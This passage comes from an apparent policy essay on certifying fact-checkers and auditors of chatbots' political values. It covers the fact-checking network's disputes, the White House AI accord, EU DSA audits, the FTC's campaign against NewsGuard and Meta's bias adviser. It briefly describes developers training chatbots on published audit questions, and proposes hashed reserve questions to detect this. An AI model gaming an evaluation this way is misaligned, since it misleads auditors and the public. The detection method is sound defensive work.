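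The network left both the rating and the badge in place. Mantzarlis told CJR (2018) that the network checks whether fact-checkers follow its standards but doesn't verify everything they publish. It had also looked for partisanship only in the magazine's fact-checking unit. Mantzarlis said it had to do this because some signatories belonged to openly political publications, such as the left-of-centre French newspaper Libération.

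The magazine was right about the headline, as Mantzarlis argued in Poynter's *America's always-on partisan goggles* (2018). But the article itself was a legal interpretation, and Mantzarlis conceded to CJR that labelling all of it false wasn't really fair. Nieman Lab (2018) also thought the headline was misleading, but was troubled that an openly conservative outlet could demote a liberal one. The penalty may have been smaller than ThinkProgress feared, since CJR found that the article drew about three times the site's average traffic even after the rating.

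### Check Your Fact

Most objections to Check Your Fact concerned its owner, The Daily Caller, a conservative news site that Tucker Carlson co-founded. Perisic (2018) noted in *Daily Caller Is One Step Closer to Becoming Facebook Fact-Checker* that its admission made it one of only two conservative media organisations on the network's list. Check Your Fact lost its certification that November. Media Matters, a progressive watchdog, said in *Facebook’s fact-checking operation partnering with division of Tucker Carlson’s toxic Daily Caller* that a Facebook executive who had worked for George W. Bush had been pushing to bring the fact-checker into the company's programme.

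Check Your Fact applied again in December 2018. In the assessment *Check Your Fact*, Graves counted 85 fact-checks in three months and found them even-handed and rigorous. Graves rated the site only partly compliant on funding, because it had given assessors details it didn't clearly show readers, but still recommended approval. The network readmitted the site, and Facebook made it a partner.

Sleeping Giants, a group that organises advertising boycotts of right-wing media, objected that The Daily Caller was responsible for death threats against the person behind the group's Twitter account. According to CJR, Baybars Orsek, who had succeeded Mantzarlis, replied that the network didn't run Facebook's programme and merely applied its own principles to sites that wanted accreditation.

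Susca (2021), in *Check Your Fact*, found the site compliant at its 2021 renewal but still had concerns, which "fall outside the bounds" of the criteria, about its relationship with The Daily Caller. Check Your Fact also reported that, at the assessor's suggestion, it had removed two reporters' internships with members of Congress from their online biographies. This made the reporters look more neutral but deprived readers of information they could have used to judge for themselves.

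The right later criticised Susca as anti-conservative, although Susca had approved a conservative site. The Dispatch's *Is a Trump Critic ‘In Charge of Who Can Become a Facebook* examined a Sky News report that had made Susca sound like the person who decided which organisations could work for Facebook. The Dispatch, itself a signatory, explained that assessors only make recommendations and that the board votes on them. Sky News corrected its report.

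### The Live Action complaint

In August 2019, Health Feedback, part of the signatory Science Feedback, checked a claim by the anti-abortion group Live Action that abortion is never medically necessary. It rated the claim inaccurate, and Facebook restricted the group's pages. Four Republican senators objected in a letter, published in *Senators Hawley, Cruz, Cramer, and Braun Blast Facebook for Censoring Pro-Life Content* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2019). They pointed out that two doctors who worked on the check performed abortions and had ties to abortion rights groups. One sat on the board of the NARAL Pro-Choice America Foundation. The senators wanted a correction and an external audit of Facebook.

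The network opened an investigation the same day and brought in a journalism professor who had never taken a public position on abortion. In its conclusions, the International Fact-Checking Network decided three things:

- The fact-check was accurate and unbiased, and Live Action's claim was false.
- Science Feedback had selected the claim properly, and its last ten fact-checks showed no systemic bias.
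- Science Feedback had fallen short of the code by not telling readers about the two doctors' positions in advocacy groups.

The finding on disclosure was sound, and it is the kind a certifier is best placed to make. Live Action was not satisfied, and its president, Lila Rose, told Fox News that Facebook had suppressed the professional judgement of thousands of doctors. According to Live Action (2019), Zuckerberg had told Hawley that the check was "clearly biased".

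A reader commenting on the network's conclusions raised a harder objection. Health Feedback had defined abortion as ending a pregnancy, while opponents of abortion distinguish intentionally killing a fetus from delivering it early to save the mother, even if it can't survive. By the opponents' definition, some of the emergency procedures that doctors would cite as necessary abortions aren't abortions. Medical evidence can show which treatments save women's lives, but not which of them should be called abortion.

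The network was also inconsistent about whether it would judge fact-checkers' verdicts. In 2018 Mantzarlis said that it checked whether fact-checkers followed its standards and didn't verify everything they published, but a year later the network formally declared a verdict on abortion accurate. By the end of 2020 it said that disputes over individual fact-checks weren't its responsibility. Of the 167 complaints it had received since that April, it counted 14 as legitimate under the code, and a large share came from one source complaining about one signatory. A certifier can defend either policy, but if it rules on some verdicts and not others, the losing side will suspect that politics decided which ones.

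Publishers had no independent body to appeal to. Facebook sent them to the fact-checker that had ruled against them, and the network sent complaints about verdicts back to Facebook. If companies ever need an AI auditor's badge to sell chatbots, someone independent of the auditor should be ready to hear appeals from the first day.

### Whether fact-checkers agree

Altuncu, Başkent and colleagues (2025), in *FACTors*, summarise three studies that looked for claims checked by more than one organisation.

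| Fact-checkers compared | Shared claims | Same verdict |
|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact and The Washington Post's Fact Checker | 77 | 49 (64%) |
| PolitiFact and Snopes | 749 | 521 (70%) |
| Five Brazilian organisations | 142 | 97 (68%) |

These figures understate the agreement because organisations use different scales. One might rate a claim "mostly false" where another rates it "false". After allowing for these differences, the researchers who compared PolitiFact and Snopes found one real conflict in 749 claims. *Community Notes vs. Snoping* (2023) looked at tweets that had replies linking to professional fact-checks. On average, 97.9% of the linked verdicts matched the majority verdict on the same tweet, though some users may have linked to the same article.

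Fact-checkers therefore seem to reach similar conclusions about the same claim, but they rarely check the same claims. Altuncu and colleagues found that only 7,327 of the 118,112 claims in their collection, or about 6%, overlapped with another organisation's. Readers have no second opinion on the rest, and the fact-checker's reason for picking each claim matters most.

### Whether the choice of claims is skewed

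Two fact-checkers could agree on every claim they both check and still both prefer to check claims that embarrass one party. *Independent fact-checking organizations exhibit a departure from political neutrality* (2024) scored how favourably fact-checks portrayed politicians, from −1 to +1. PolitiFact was about four times as negative towards Republicans as towards Democrats, Check Your Fact six times and Snopes seven times. A conservative company owns Check Your Fact, yet Donald Trump scored −0.48 both there and at PolitiFact, so left-wing bias alone can't easily explain the results. Republicans may have made more false claims in those years, or all three organisations may have focused on the politician who got the most attention.

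*Is Fact-Checking Politically Neutral?* (2023) analysed 35,014 statements that PolitiFact and Snopes had checked and found that false statements were more likely than true ones to mention Democrats and less likely to mention Republicans. This may be because fact-checkers debunked many false attacks on Democrats, or because they overlooked false attacks on Republicans.

Neither study can settle the argument, because nobody has a list of all the false claims politicians make. Suppose 60 of a fact-checker's 100 false verdicts concern Republicans. That is harsh on Republicans if they made half of the important false claims, fair if they made 60% and lenient if 70%. Fact-checkers also seek out doubtful-seeming claims. According to *Fact-check?* (2026), 39 organisations rated only 8% of the claims they checked as true. The share of a party's checked claims that turn out false is therefore a poor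 guide to how often its politicians lie.

Platforms influence the selection too. Facebook's *Responding to The Guardian* (2018) explained that the company's software listed suspicious posts, partly based on users' reports and disbelieving comments. Fact-checkers could choose from the list or add their own. If one party's supporters reported posts more often, the list could lean against the other party before any fact-checker saw it.

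Some critics also complain that fact-checkers choose claims that facts can't settle. AEI, a conservative think tank, cites PolitiFact for rating Trump's claim that he had stopped six wars "mostly false", even though nobody can know what would have happened without him.

The network rewrote its code in 2020 to deal with selection more directly. Orsek and Ozsoy argue that parties rarely produce equal numbers of checkable claims, so insisting on equal numbers would create a false balance. That is reasonable, but people with different politics will judge a claim's importance differently.

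A small sample won't reveal much either. Suppose an organisation draws 70% of its targets from one party when fair selection would draw half from each. An assessor who reads ten fact-checks and becomes suspicious only if eight or more target the same party has a 62% chance of missing the skew. With 100 fact-checks and a threshold of 60, that chance falls to about 1%. The ten fact-checks in the Live Action investigation could have exposed an extreme bias, but probably not a moderate one.

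### When the main customer leaves

In January 2025 Meta announced that it was ending its American fact-checking programme and turning to Community Notes, in which users write corrections that appear with a post. Barro, in *Meta Is Right to Fire the Fact-Checkers*, welcomed the change and argued that fact-checkers' biases had overwhelmingly leaned left. Tech Policy Press' *Some Facts About Fact-Checking* rejected that charge and called the decision a gesture to win the Trump administration's favour. In the *Meta Election Integrity Letter* (2026) from Rep. Kevin Mullin's office, members of Congress complained that notes, unlike the old ratings, don't slow a post's spread. The two methods may reach similar verdicts more often than one would expect from this dispute. On Twitter, volunteers' notes and linked professional checks agreed on 80.2% of the tweets that both covered.

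Meta's money had helped the profession grow, and many organisations had come to depend on it. The International Fact-Checking Network surveyed 141 signatories in 71 countries for its *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026). Meta's programme, which continued outside the United States, provided on average 34.3% of their revenue in 2025, down from 45.5% in 2024. Of the participants who answered a further question, 37.7% got more than half their income from it. Overall, 76% of organisations described their finances as vulnerable or in crisis, and 38.3% had cut staff.

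These organisations were still certified, and no one had shown that they had violated the code. Certification couldn't protect them from a customer that no longer wanted their service. AI auditors that depend on a few developers could face the same problem.

Europe has a second certifier, the European Fact-Checking Standards Network (EFCSN), with its own code. Some organisations belong to both it and the older network. Competition could give organisations an alternative if one certifier treated them unfairly, though it could also let them choose the certifier with easier requirements. Competition is a weaker check on a shared outlook among assessors, because both networks recruit them from journalism professors, researchers and media consultants.

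The older network had about 182 signatories in early 2026 and was still admitting new ones that summer. Nearly three in ten of the organisations it surveyed faced government pressure or interference in 2025. The network has also protested against American visa restrictions aimed at fact-checkers, according to Poynter's *News Releases*.

### The gap in the White House accord

AI developers are about to hire auditors without any equivalent of the fact-checkers' code. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI company signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

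- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended
- an internal team that checks these controls
- an external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether they work
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes problems.

The accord is voluntary, although Trump called it morally binding. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that in early December the companies each agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for their technical safety controls by 31 January 2027. Nobody has set a date for the auditors to finish. The deadline for hiring auditors falls a month before the deadline for the standards that they will presumably apply. An auditor that helps to write those standards would be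 reviewing its own work.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord also doesn't define who is qualified to be an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties and independent reviews of auditors' work. Desai's firm sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from such rules, but the gap is real. The AEF-1 standard, which evaluators can choose to adopt, fills part of the gap, and California's criteria for licensed verification organisations aren't due until 2028.

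The accord covers safety, so a company could comply fully without anyone examining its chatbot's answers on abortion. But buyers of political audits are likely to copy the standards for who qualifies as a safety auditor.

### An auditor of auditors

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a paper led by the nonprofit AVERI, has the fullest plan for filling the gap. It proposes an accreditation programme with special endorsements for particular skills and several tiers, so that a new firm could qualify for simple audits before harder ones. The people who already evaluate AI would set up the programme. Policymakers would then create an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit that could withdraw accreditation. The government would have final approval over its standards. Meanwhile, companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers would pay for public assessments of how good existing audits are.

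The plan's contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would be obvious candidates for accreditation. These staff know what a good evaluation requires, but if they also decided who gets accredited, the programme would have the same weakness as the fact-checkers' board. Government approval of the standards is meant to give the new body more legitimacy than an association of evaluators would have.

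The model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 through the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. It registers the firms that audit listed companies, inspects a selection of their audits and can fine or ban them. Fees on listed companies and brokers fund the board, so no audit firm can cut its budget. Only two of its five members may be accountants, so they cannot outvote the others.

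When inspectors find a bad audit, they usually conclude that the firm gathered too little evidence to support its opinion, which doesn't necessarily mean the company's accounts were wrong. The board can therefore discipline auditors without replacing their verdicts with its own. The fact-checking network tried to do the same, but less consistently. The inspections themselves also need protection. In 2019 the accounting firm KPMG paid $50 million to settle charges that included altering old audit work after it obtained stolen information about which audits the board would inspect.

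For contested values, a certifier could examine a lot of an auditor's work in this way:

| Part of the audit | What the certifier can check | What it should leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of questions | Whether the auditor published its full list of issues and drew the sample at random | Whether another list would be fairer |
| Scoring | Whether both camps took part and followed the published rules | Whether equal approval is a better standard than coverage |
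| Ties | Whether the auditor disclosed them and kept people with conflicts out of neutral roles | Whether readers should trust a particular donor |
| Complaints | Whether someone independent answered them on time | Whether the chatbot's politics are acceptable |

It is easier to check how an AI auditor selects issues than how a fact-checker selects claims. A chatbot answers whatever an auditor asks, so the auditor can publish a list of 300 issues and draw 60 of them in a public lottery. Inspectors can verify the draw without taking a position on any of the issues. Critics will dispute the list instead, so people on opposing sides and a public panel should agree on it beforehand. The certificate should also state that the certifier checked the auditor's procedure and didn't endorse its verdict, since most people will assume that a badge covers both.

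### Who would appoint the board

The Securities and Exchange Commission appoints the accounting board and can remove its members. In 2017 the commission replaced all five under Jay Clayton, who now chairs the White House's AI task force. In 2021, under a chair appointed by President Biden, it removed the board's chairman. Investors can accept this because both parties want company accounts to be true. But the parties want different things on contested values, so a new administration could use its appointments against auditors it disliked. A compulsory levy would carry the same risk. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests giving the government final approval of the standards for safety audits. Doing the same for contested values would also let the government define what counts as a fair test.

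Letting auditors elect the board would keep politicians out but give insiders control. The two parties could instead appoint equal numbers of members, as they do in practice at the Federal Election Commission. But that commission needs four votes from its six members to act, and it has often been unable to because they split evenly. Equal appointments would also leave out people who support neither party.

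California's redistricting commission is a better model. Officials draw its first eight members by lot from a screened pool, and those eight choose the other six. A board for value audits could borrow this method, along with the commission's requirement that major decisions win votes from Democrats, Republicans and people in neither party. The board would also need a rule for deadlocks over renewing an auditor's certification. If the certification lapsed in a deadlock, either party's members could remove an auditor by refusing to vote for renewal, and if it continued, they could protect a bad one. The board could instead extend the certification for one year and have two outside assessors, drawn by lot from lists that each side had approved, inspect the auditor's work and publish their findings.

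Even a well-designed board would be dangerous if auditors needed its permission to publish. A newspaper or a church should be able to test chatbots and report the results without a certificate. Certification should therefore be voluntary for auditors who work on contested values. A government that wants certified audits for its own purchases should accept certificates from more than one certifier.

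## Publishing the findings and resisting political pressure

Even if an auditor doesn't need a certificate to publish, a developer can still ask for a delay, a funder can ask for softer wording, and an official can scare away the auditor's customers. The auditor can refuse such requests much more easily if everyone signs the terms of publication before anyone knows the results.

### Terms to agree before testing begins

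The contract should name a publication date and give the auditor alone the power to change the report. The developer gets a draft for ten working days to point out factual errors, such as a wrong version number, and anything that would expose private data. The funder sees the same draft at the same time. The auditor decides which corrections to accept and publishes a list of them. If the developer doesn't respond, the auditor publishes the report anyway. METR let Anthropic keep a veto over METR's review of the company's risk report, but an auditor who tests a public chatbot doesn't need to grant one.

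Diakopoulos wants auditors to be clear about which questions they did and didn't ask, the thresholds they used and the limits of their samples. A company has less room to dispute what the findings mean when the method is harder to attack, so the auditor should publish the scoring rules, the formula, the transcripts and each camp's scores.

Publishing the questions makes it easier to train a chatbot to pass. Keeping them secret works only until the auditor uses them, because the developer can then read them in its chatbot's logs. An auditor can get around this by writing twice as many questions as it needs. It picks half at random for this year's audit, publishes them with the answers, and saves the rest for next year. To prove later that it hasn't altered the saved questions, it publishes a cryptographic hash of them now. The hash is a short string computed from the text, and changing even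 one word would produce a different string.

Suppose the auditors publish 200 of their 400 questions and hold the rest in reserve, and next year the chatbot passes 95% of the published ones and 80% of the reserve. Chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 7 points, so the developer has probably trained the chatbot on the published questions or on something very like them. The public can't check the reserve questions for slant while they are secret, so one person from each political camp should inspect them under a promise of confidentiality.

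The auditor should publish the developer's reply next to the finding. Readers of Convovo's result, for example, need to see OpenAI's objection that Convovo's test of the API didn't match what ChatGPT users see. Scorers and panel members who disagree with the verdict should be able to publish a dissent, provided they name the rule they would change and calculate the result under the changed rule. Developers will quote a favourable dissent and ignore the majority, but readers can at least check the calculation and see how unusual the dissenter's result is by comparing it with the range the auditor got from alternative tests.

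The fact-checkers' disputes showed why someone outside the audit team should decide complaints. This reviewer can order a correction within 30 days if the auditor got a fact wrong or broke its own rules. A complaint that the standard is unfair should wait for the review before the next audit, so that the losing side can't reopen the definition of fairness after seeing the score.

The verdict also needs an expiry date, because a chatbot's answers can change. In autumn 2026 The Washington Post tested where chatbots got their election information. *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026) reports that Claude at first relied on established voter guides from nonprofits, but in the second round often linked to the Ballot Brief, a website that one man built with AI to influence chatbots' answers. A sensible rule is that a verdict lapses after six months,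 or sooner if the developer replaces the model or rewrites its standing instructions on politics. After that, the developer can't advertise the result, and critics shouldn't cite it as current.

### Europe's compulsory audits

The European Union has already tried formal audits of value-laden risks. Its Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" they create, including harm to civic discourse and elections, and to hire an outside auditor every year. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) explains that the auditor must assess, with "a reasonable level of assurance", whether the company has complied. In accounting, that phrase means high but not absolute confidence.

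The platforms choose and pay these auditors, so this is the auditee-pays model with some safeguards. Fees can't depend on the result. An auditor can't have sold the platform other services in the previous year that were connected with the audit. It also can't audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row, while Gujarat's factories had to change firms after three.

*Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023) reproduces the article on what the report must contain. The auditor must list its main findings and the third parties it consulted, and give an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". An opinion other than "positive" must come with recommendations and a timetable. The platform has a month to explain how it will act on them, or why it won't. It must publish the report within three months of receiving it, but can remove confidential material. *Doing Audits Right*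 (2025) lists many of the first reports, including one on Pinterest by the accounting firm EY, which Pinterest published with redactions.

In the first reports, published in late 2024, auditors found that platforms met many of their duties but fell short on others. Under the detailed rules, one negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative, so a platform that broke a minor reporting duty could get the same overall opinion as one that ignored a threat to an election. Some auditors also gave no opinion on duties that the European Commission, which enforces the law, was already investigating, so their reports lacked an independent view of some of the most disputed matters.

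The deeper trouble is that the law doesn't define how much harm to civic discourse is too much. According to *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), the draft rules told auditors to consider three risks familiar from accounting. Inherent risk is the chance that something goes wrong without any safeguards, control risk is the chance that the platform's safeguards miss it, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor misses it too. Accountants often multiply them:

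audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

If the three probabilities are 50%, 40% and 25%, they multiply to a 5% chance that a fault goes unnoticed. This calculation makes sense for unpaid invoices because everyone agrees on what an error is. Nobody can calculate the chance of missing harm to civic discourse until someone has defined that harm.

In practice, platforms supply the benchmarks against which auditors judge them, and an auditor who finds a benchmark poor can still give a positive opinion with a comment attached. Daniel Holznagel, a German judge who reviewed the first reports, criticised auditors for deferring to these benchmarks. An auditor can confirm that a platform followed its own procedure for assessing risks to an election without saying whether the platform harmed the election. Researchers have suggested more concrete methods. *Auditing Recommender Systems*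 proposes starting from specific scenarios of harm, and *Doing Audits Right* looks at sampling posts and checking their content against the law. Under either method, somebody must still decide what counts as harm, and European law currently leaves much of that decision to the company under audit.

### NewsGuard's ratings and chatbot audits

Europe's platform auditors work largely out of public view, but NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, has faced much more opposition. Two journalists, Steven Brill and Gordon Crovitz, founded it in 2018. According to NewsGuard's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), its staff have rated 38,742 news sources on nine published criteria worth a total of 100 points. The criteria include whether a source repeatedly publishes provably false information, corrects its errors, discloses its owners and refers to differing viewpoints.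 NewsGuard asks sites for comment before it publishes a rating and includes the relevant comments with it. It says more than 2,000 sites have improved their practices as a result.

Newsmax, a conservative network with a low NewsGuard score, has accused the company of bias since 2022. The Media Research Center, a conservative watchdog, has reported that left-leaning outlets score roughly 25 points higher on average than right-leaning ones. NewsGuard answers that Fox News outscores MSNBC, the Washington Examiner outscores the Daily Beast, and the Daily Caller outscores the Daily Kos.

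Both arguments are weak. The averages could differ because the outlets behave differently, and three chosen pairs can't rule out bias across thousands of ratings. The left-leaning site Consortium News sued NewsGuard over its low rating, but that also proves little, since a rater can annoy both sides and still treat one worse. A better test would have conservative and progressive reviewers apply the nine criteria to the same articles with the outlets' names removed. They would probably agree about provably false claims and disagree more about whether an article treated differing viewpoints fairly.

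NewsGuard also audits chatbots. In September 2026 its analysts published, through POLITICO, a test of how seven chatbots use partisan sites that look like local newspapers. The prompts involved six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that 48.2% of the 168 answers cited at least one of these sites, and that only one answer identified a site as partisan. ChatGPT cited them most often, in 70.8% of its answers, and Grok least often, in 29.2%. The ranking of the other five means little because each chatbot gave only 24 answers, so Claude's 50% and Gemini's 41.7% are just two answers apart.

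Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. NewsGuard pointed out that the progressive networks had published far more during the period, which may explain the difference. Still, a rater trying to protect the left would have had little reason to publicise those figures.

NewsGuard had a commercial reason to publicise the missing labels, though. It sells a $4.95-a-month browser extension that displays its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini, so publicising the finding that chatbots don't warn users about partisan sources also promotes its product. POLITICO didn't repeat the test, but two news organisations found much the same problem the following month. Huo (2026) reports for NPR in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* that ChatGPT picked up another group of lookalike sites, while Google's products avoided promoting them.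 Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026) adds that ChatGPT cited the network in 19 responses, about half of those NPR collected. All 16 stories on one site, the Kalamazoo Beacon, concerned the same Democratic candidate.

The Washington Post's test found chatbots citing a source from the other side of the political spectrum, the Ballot Brief, whose creator is right-wing according to Werdmuller. ChatGPT cited it in 22% of its election answers and Microsoft's Copilot in 75%. These tests make it hard to dismiss NewsGuard's general finding as a sales pitch, although they don't confirm its percentages because they used different questions.

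### The Federal Trade Commission's campaign

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces American competition and consumer law. In November 2024, Andrew Ferguson accused NewsGuard of leading "collusive ad-boycotts" to censor conservative media. Shortly afterwards, President Trump chose him to chair the FTC. On 20 May 2025, the FTC sent NewsGuard a 31-part legal demand covering its methods, customers, finances and communications since 2018. NewsGuard handed over more than 40,000 pages. It says its legal costs equal almost 30% of its revenue from the services it sells to advertisers.

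The FTC's next step affected those advertisers directly. In June 2025 it proposed to let Omnicom buy a rival, Interpublic, and become the world's largest advertising agency, if Omnicom agreed not to steer advertising according to publishers' political views. Newsmax complained that Omnicom could still use NewsGuard. In September the FTC widened its definition of political views to include opinions on whether news reports are true and whether publishers meet journalistic standards. A long-standing NewsGuard client then decided not to renew its contract.

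In the FTC's defence, Ferguson writes in *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand* that the agency was investigating whether advertisers and agencies had illegally agreed to use shared lists of unsuitable publishers. The FTC sent such demands to 17 recipients, including NewsGuard, and staff had narrowed the one NewsGuard received. Ferguson adds that NewsGuard hadn't changed what it published, and that licensing ratings to paying clients isn't the same as reporting news to the public. NewsGuard claims that only Newsmax and groups it funds had asked for the wider Omnicom order, but the FTC also lists a comment from the British channel GB News.

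Competitors who agree to boycott a publisher may break the law whatever the publisher's politics, and a rater that helped organise the boycott shouldn't escape liability by calling itself a journalist. According to *Nebraska Joins FTC and Coalition of States to Restore Competition* (Nebraska Attorney General's Office, 2026), the advertising agencies used their trade associations to set a common "Brand Safety Floor". If they did, the FTC had good reason to investigate.

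The settlements, however, restrict far more than collusion. An agency would breach them if it independently chose to direct clients' money by accuracy ratings, unless the advertiser had explicitly asked for it. NewsGuard puts its share of the market for such tools at less than 0.1%, which makes it an unlikely leader of any collusion. Ferguson had also named the company as a culprit before the investigation began. There is therefore stronger evidence that an inquiry into the agencies was legitimate than that this inquiry needed to restrict the use of NewsGuard's opinions.

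NewsGuard sued the FTC in February 2026, with lawyers from the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group. The FTC refused in March to cancel its demand for records, then canceled it in April, a day after three more ad agencies, Dentsu, WPP and Publicis, accepted similar restrictions. UPI reported that the agencies admitted no wrongdoing. U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings* reports that the FTC told the court it no longer needed the records because of the settlements. Judge Dabney Friedrich then denied a preliminary injunction against the FTC, because NewsGuard hadn't shown irreparable harm, the company's lawyer told the Tracker. NewsGuard appealed at once, and it can also ask for an injunction again.

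Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* reports that an appeals panel has since questioned NewsGuard's lawyer about what harm the FTC caused, but no ruling had emerged by early December. A sixth agency, Havas, has settled, and the FTC now has orders covering all of the "Big Six". The main effect of the pressure on NewsGuard has been the loss of customers, and it still publishes its ratings under its own criteria.

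### Meta and Robby Starbuck

Political pressure can also change whom a developer listens to. In 2024 Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist known for campaigns against companies' diversity programmes, discovered that Meta's chatbot was falsely linking him to the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. He sued for defamation in April 2025. The two sides settled that August, and Meta took him on as an adviser on political and ideological bias in its AI. They didn't disclose whether Meta paid him.

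Several facts support reading this as partisan capture. Meta gave the role to someone who was suing it, instead of choosing an adviser by published criteria. It announced no progressive counterpart. The settlement also came about two weeks after President Trump's order against "woke AI", when a company that wanted government contracts had an obvious reason to please conservatives. If Meta had settled with a progressive activist under a Democratic president on the same terms, conservatives would have been right to object.

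On the other side, Starbuck had a real grievance because a chatbot had made false claims about him, and people harmed by a product often make useful advisers. Meta can also ignore his advice, since he isn't an auditor. When the company released Llama 4 in April 2025, before he sued, it complained that leading language models leaned left, so it may already have wanted to move in this direction. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, an accuser would need to show that Meta's chatbot changed, that the change departed from some defensible idea of fairness, and that Starbuck plausibly caused it. Nobody has shown this publicly.

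The appointment is therefore good evidence that Meta wanted peace with conservatives, but weak evidence that one activist captured its AI. Meta could clear up much of the doubt by publishing his recommendations and its responses, and by appointing advisers who disagree with him. A similar arrangement would be harder for an outside auditor to defend. Someone who got the job by settling a lawsuit with the developer would have financial and political ties to declare, and should not hold any neutral role.

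### What the law protects

American law gives raters strong protection against lawsuits from the companies they criticise. In March 2025 a federal judge dismissed Consortium News's lawsuit, holding that NewsGuard's ratings were protected editorial opinion. A verdict that a chatbot leans left would probably count as opinion too, but a false statement that it refused 30% of requests from conservatives might not. Auditors should therefore keep their counts separate from their judgements and preserve the records behind the counts.

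The First Amendment also limits how officials can pressure private companies. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court stopped a Rhode Island commission from using veiled threats to keep distributors from selling books it disliked. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the NRA accused a New York regulator of pressing insurers to drop it. The Court unanimously held that officials can't coerce private companies into punishing someone else's speech. R Street Institute's *A First Amendment Win* argues that the FTC's treatment of NewsGuard closely fits the *Vullo* test.

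Courts have blocked some of the FTC's other demands. Media Matters, a progressive watchdog, won a preliminary injunction in August 2025, and an appeals court left it in place by a vote of two to one (MediaPost, *Court Preserves Block On FTC Probe Of Media Matters*). The dissenting judge called the evidence of retaliation "sparse" (Today's General Counsel, *Appeals Court Backs Media Matters in FTC Subpoena Fight*). In May 2026, another judge paused FTC investigations of two medical groups that support gender-affirming care (Bloomberg Government, *Judge Pauses FTC Probe into Transgender Health Provider Groups*, 2026).

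These protections apply to groups on both the left and the right. *Media Matters Says Justices' New Ruling Secures Its FTC Win* (Dreid, 2026) describes how Media Matters is relying on a Supreme Court victory by an anti-abortion pregnancy centre, which had challenged a demand from New Jersey's Democratic attorney general. But anyone who sues over official pressure has to connect it to a specific harm. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court rejected a case about the Biden administration's pressure on social media companies because the plaintiffs hadn't made that connection. NewsGuard has faced a similar difficulty.

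The government has more freedom when it is the customer. It can specify the neutrality it wants in a chatbot, as M-26-04 does, and decline to hire an auditor whose methods it thinks are poor. It can't normally punish a contractor for speech on public matters, or use a grant to dictate what the recipient says outside the funded work. These limits are hard to enforce, because an agency that drops an auditor after an unwelcome finding can always say it disliked the method. The same appeals court has heard a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon that began when the company refused to lift limits on using its AI for lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance of Americans, according to Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review*.

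An audit can also be used against the developer. In July 2026 the FTC asked for comments on a proposed policy on the accuracy of AI. Masnick (2026), in *The FTC Would Like To Decide Which AI Answers Are Too Woke*, expects the agency to use the policy against answers that offend the administration. Masnick is a hostile critic, but an auditor who reports that a chatbot leans left should still state plainly that the finding concerns values and doesn't show that the answers are false or deceptive.

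### Defences and what they cost

Lawsuits are slow, and NewsGuard had spent heavily before any judge considered its case. An auditor needs defences that work sooner.

| Defence | What it protects against | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Several funders | One funder withdrawing over a bad result | More fundraising, and more ties to disclose |
| Fixed terms for the director and the money | Dismissal or a budget cut after publication | A poor director is hard to remove |
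| Bases in more than one jurisdiction | One government blocking publication or seizing records | Extra legal bills, stricter libel law in places such as England, and accusations of foreign interference |
| Reproducible methods | Claims that the auditor made up the result | Developers can train for the test, and critics can pick the rerun they like |
| Rival audits | Dependence on one organisation's word | Duplicate spending, and more results for partisans to choose from |

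Having several funders helps only if the same threat can't reach them all. An auditor with six advertising agencies as customers would have looked well diversified in 2024, but within two years the FTC had orders against all six. A safer mix would combine sources that answer to different people, such as a university, a subscription business and foundations with opposing politics.

Fixed terms also protect auditors less than they appear to. The law creating the FTC allowed a president to remove commissioners only for specified causes, yet President Trump dismissed its two Democrats in March 2025 without citing any of them. A private auditor can protect itself better by collecting several years of funding in advance, because funders cannot withdraw money they have already paid.

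Reproducible methods and rival audits protect a finding even if the auditor shuts down. If NewsGuard closed, NPR's and the Post's evidence on chatbots' sources would remain. For an auditor of contested values with a small budget, the best first investment is probably publishing everything needed to repeat the test. A second audit by people with different politics should come next.

All of these defences can also protect a bad auditor. An organisation with secure money, a director nobody can dismiss and strong legal protection may treat every complaint as an attack. Newsmax has an interest in discrediting NewsGuard, but it could still be right about a particular rating. The auditor should therefore be free to reach its own conclusions, but the outside reviewer should keep the power to order corrections and to recommend dismissing a director who breaks the published rules. If a senator shows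 that the auditor dropped twelve questions after seeing the scores, the auditor should publish a correction, however partisan the senator is. If the senator threatens the auditor's customers, the auditor should publish the threat and leave the scores unchanged.
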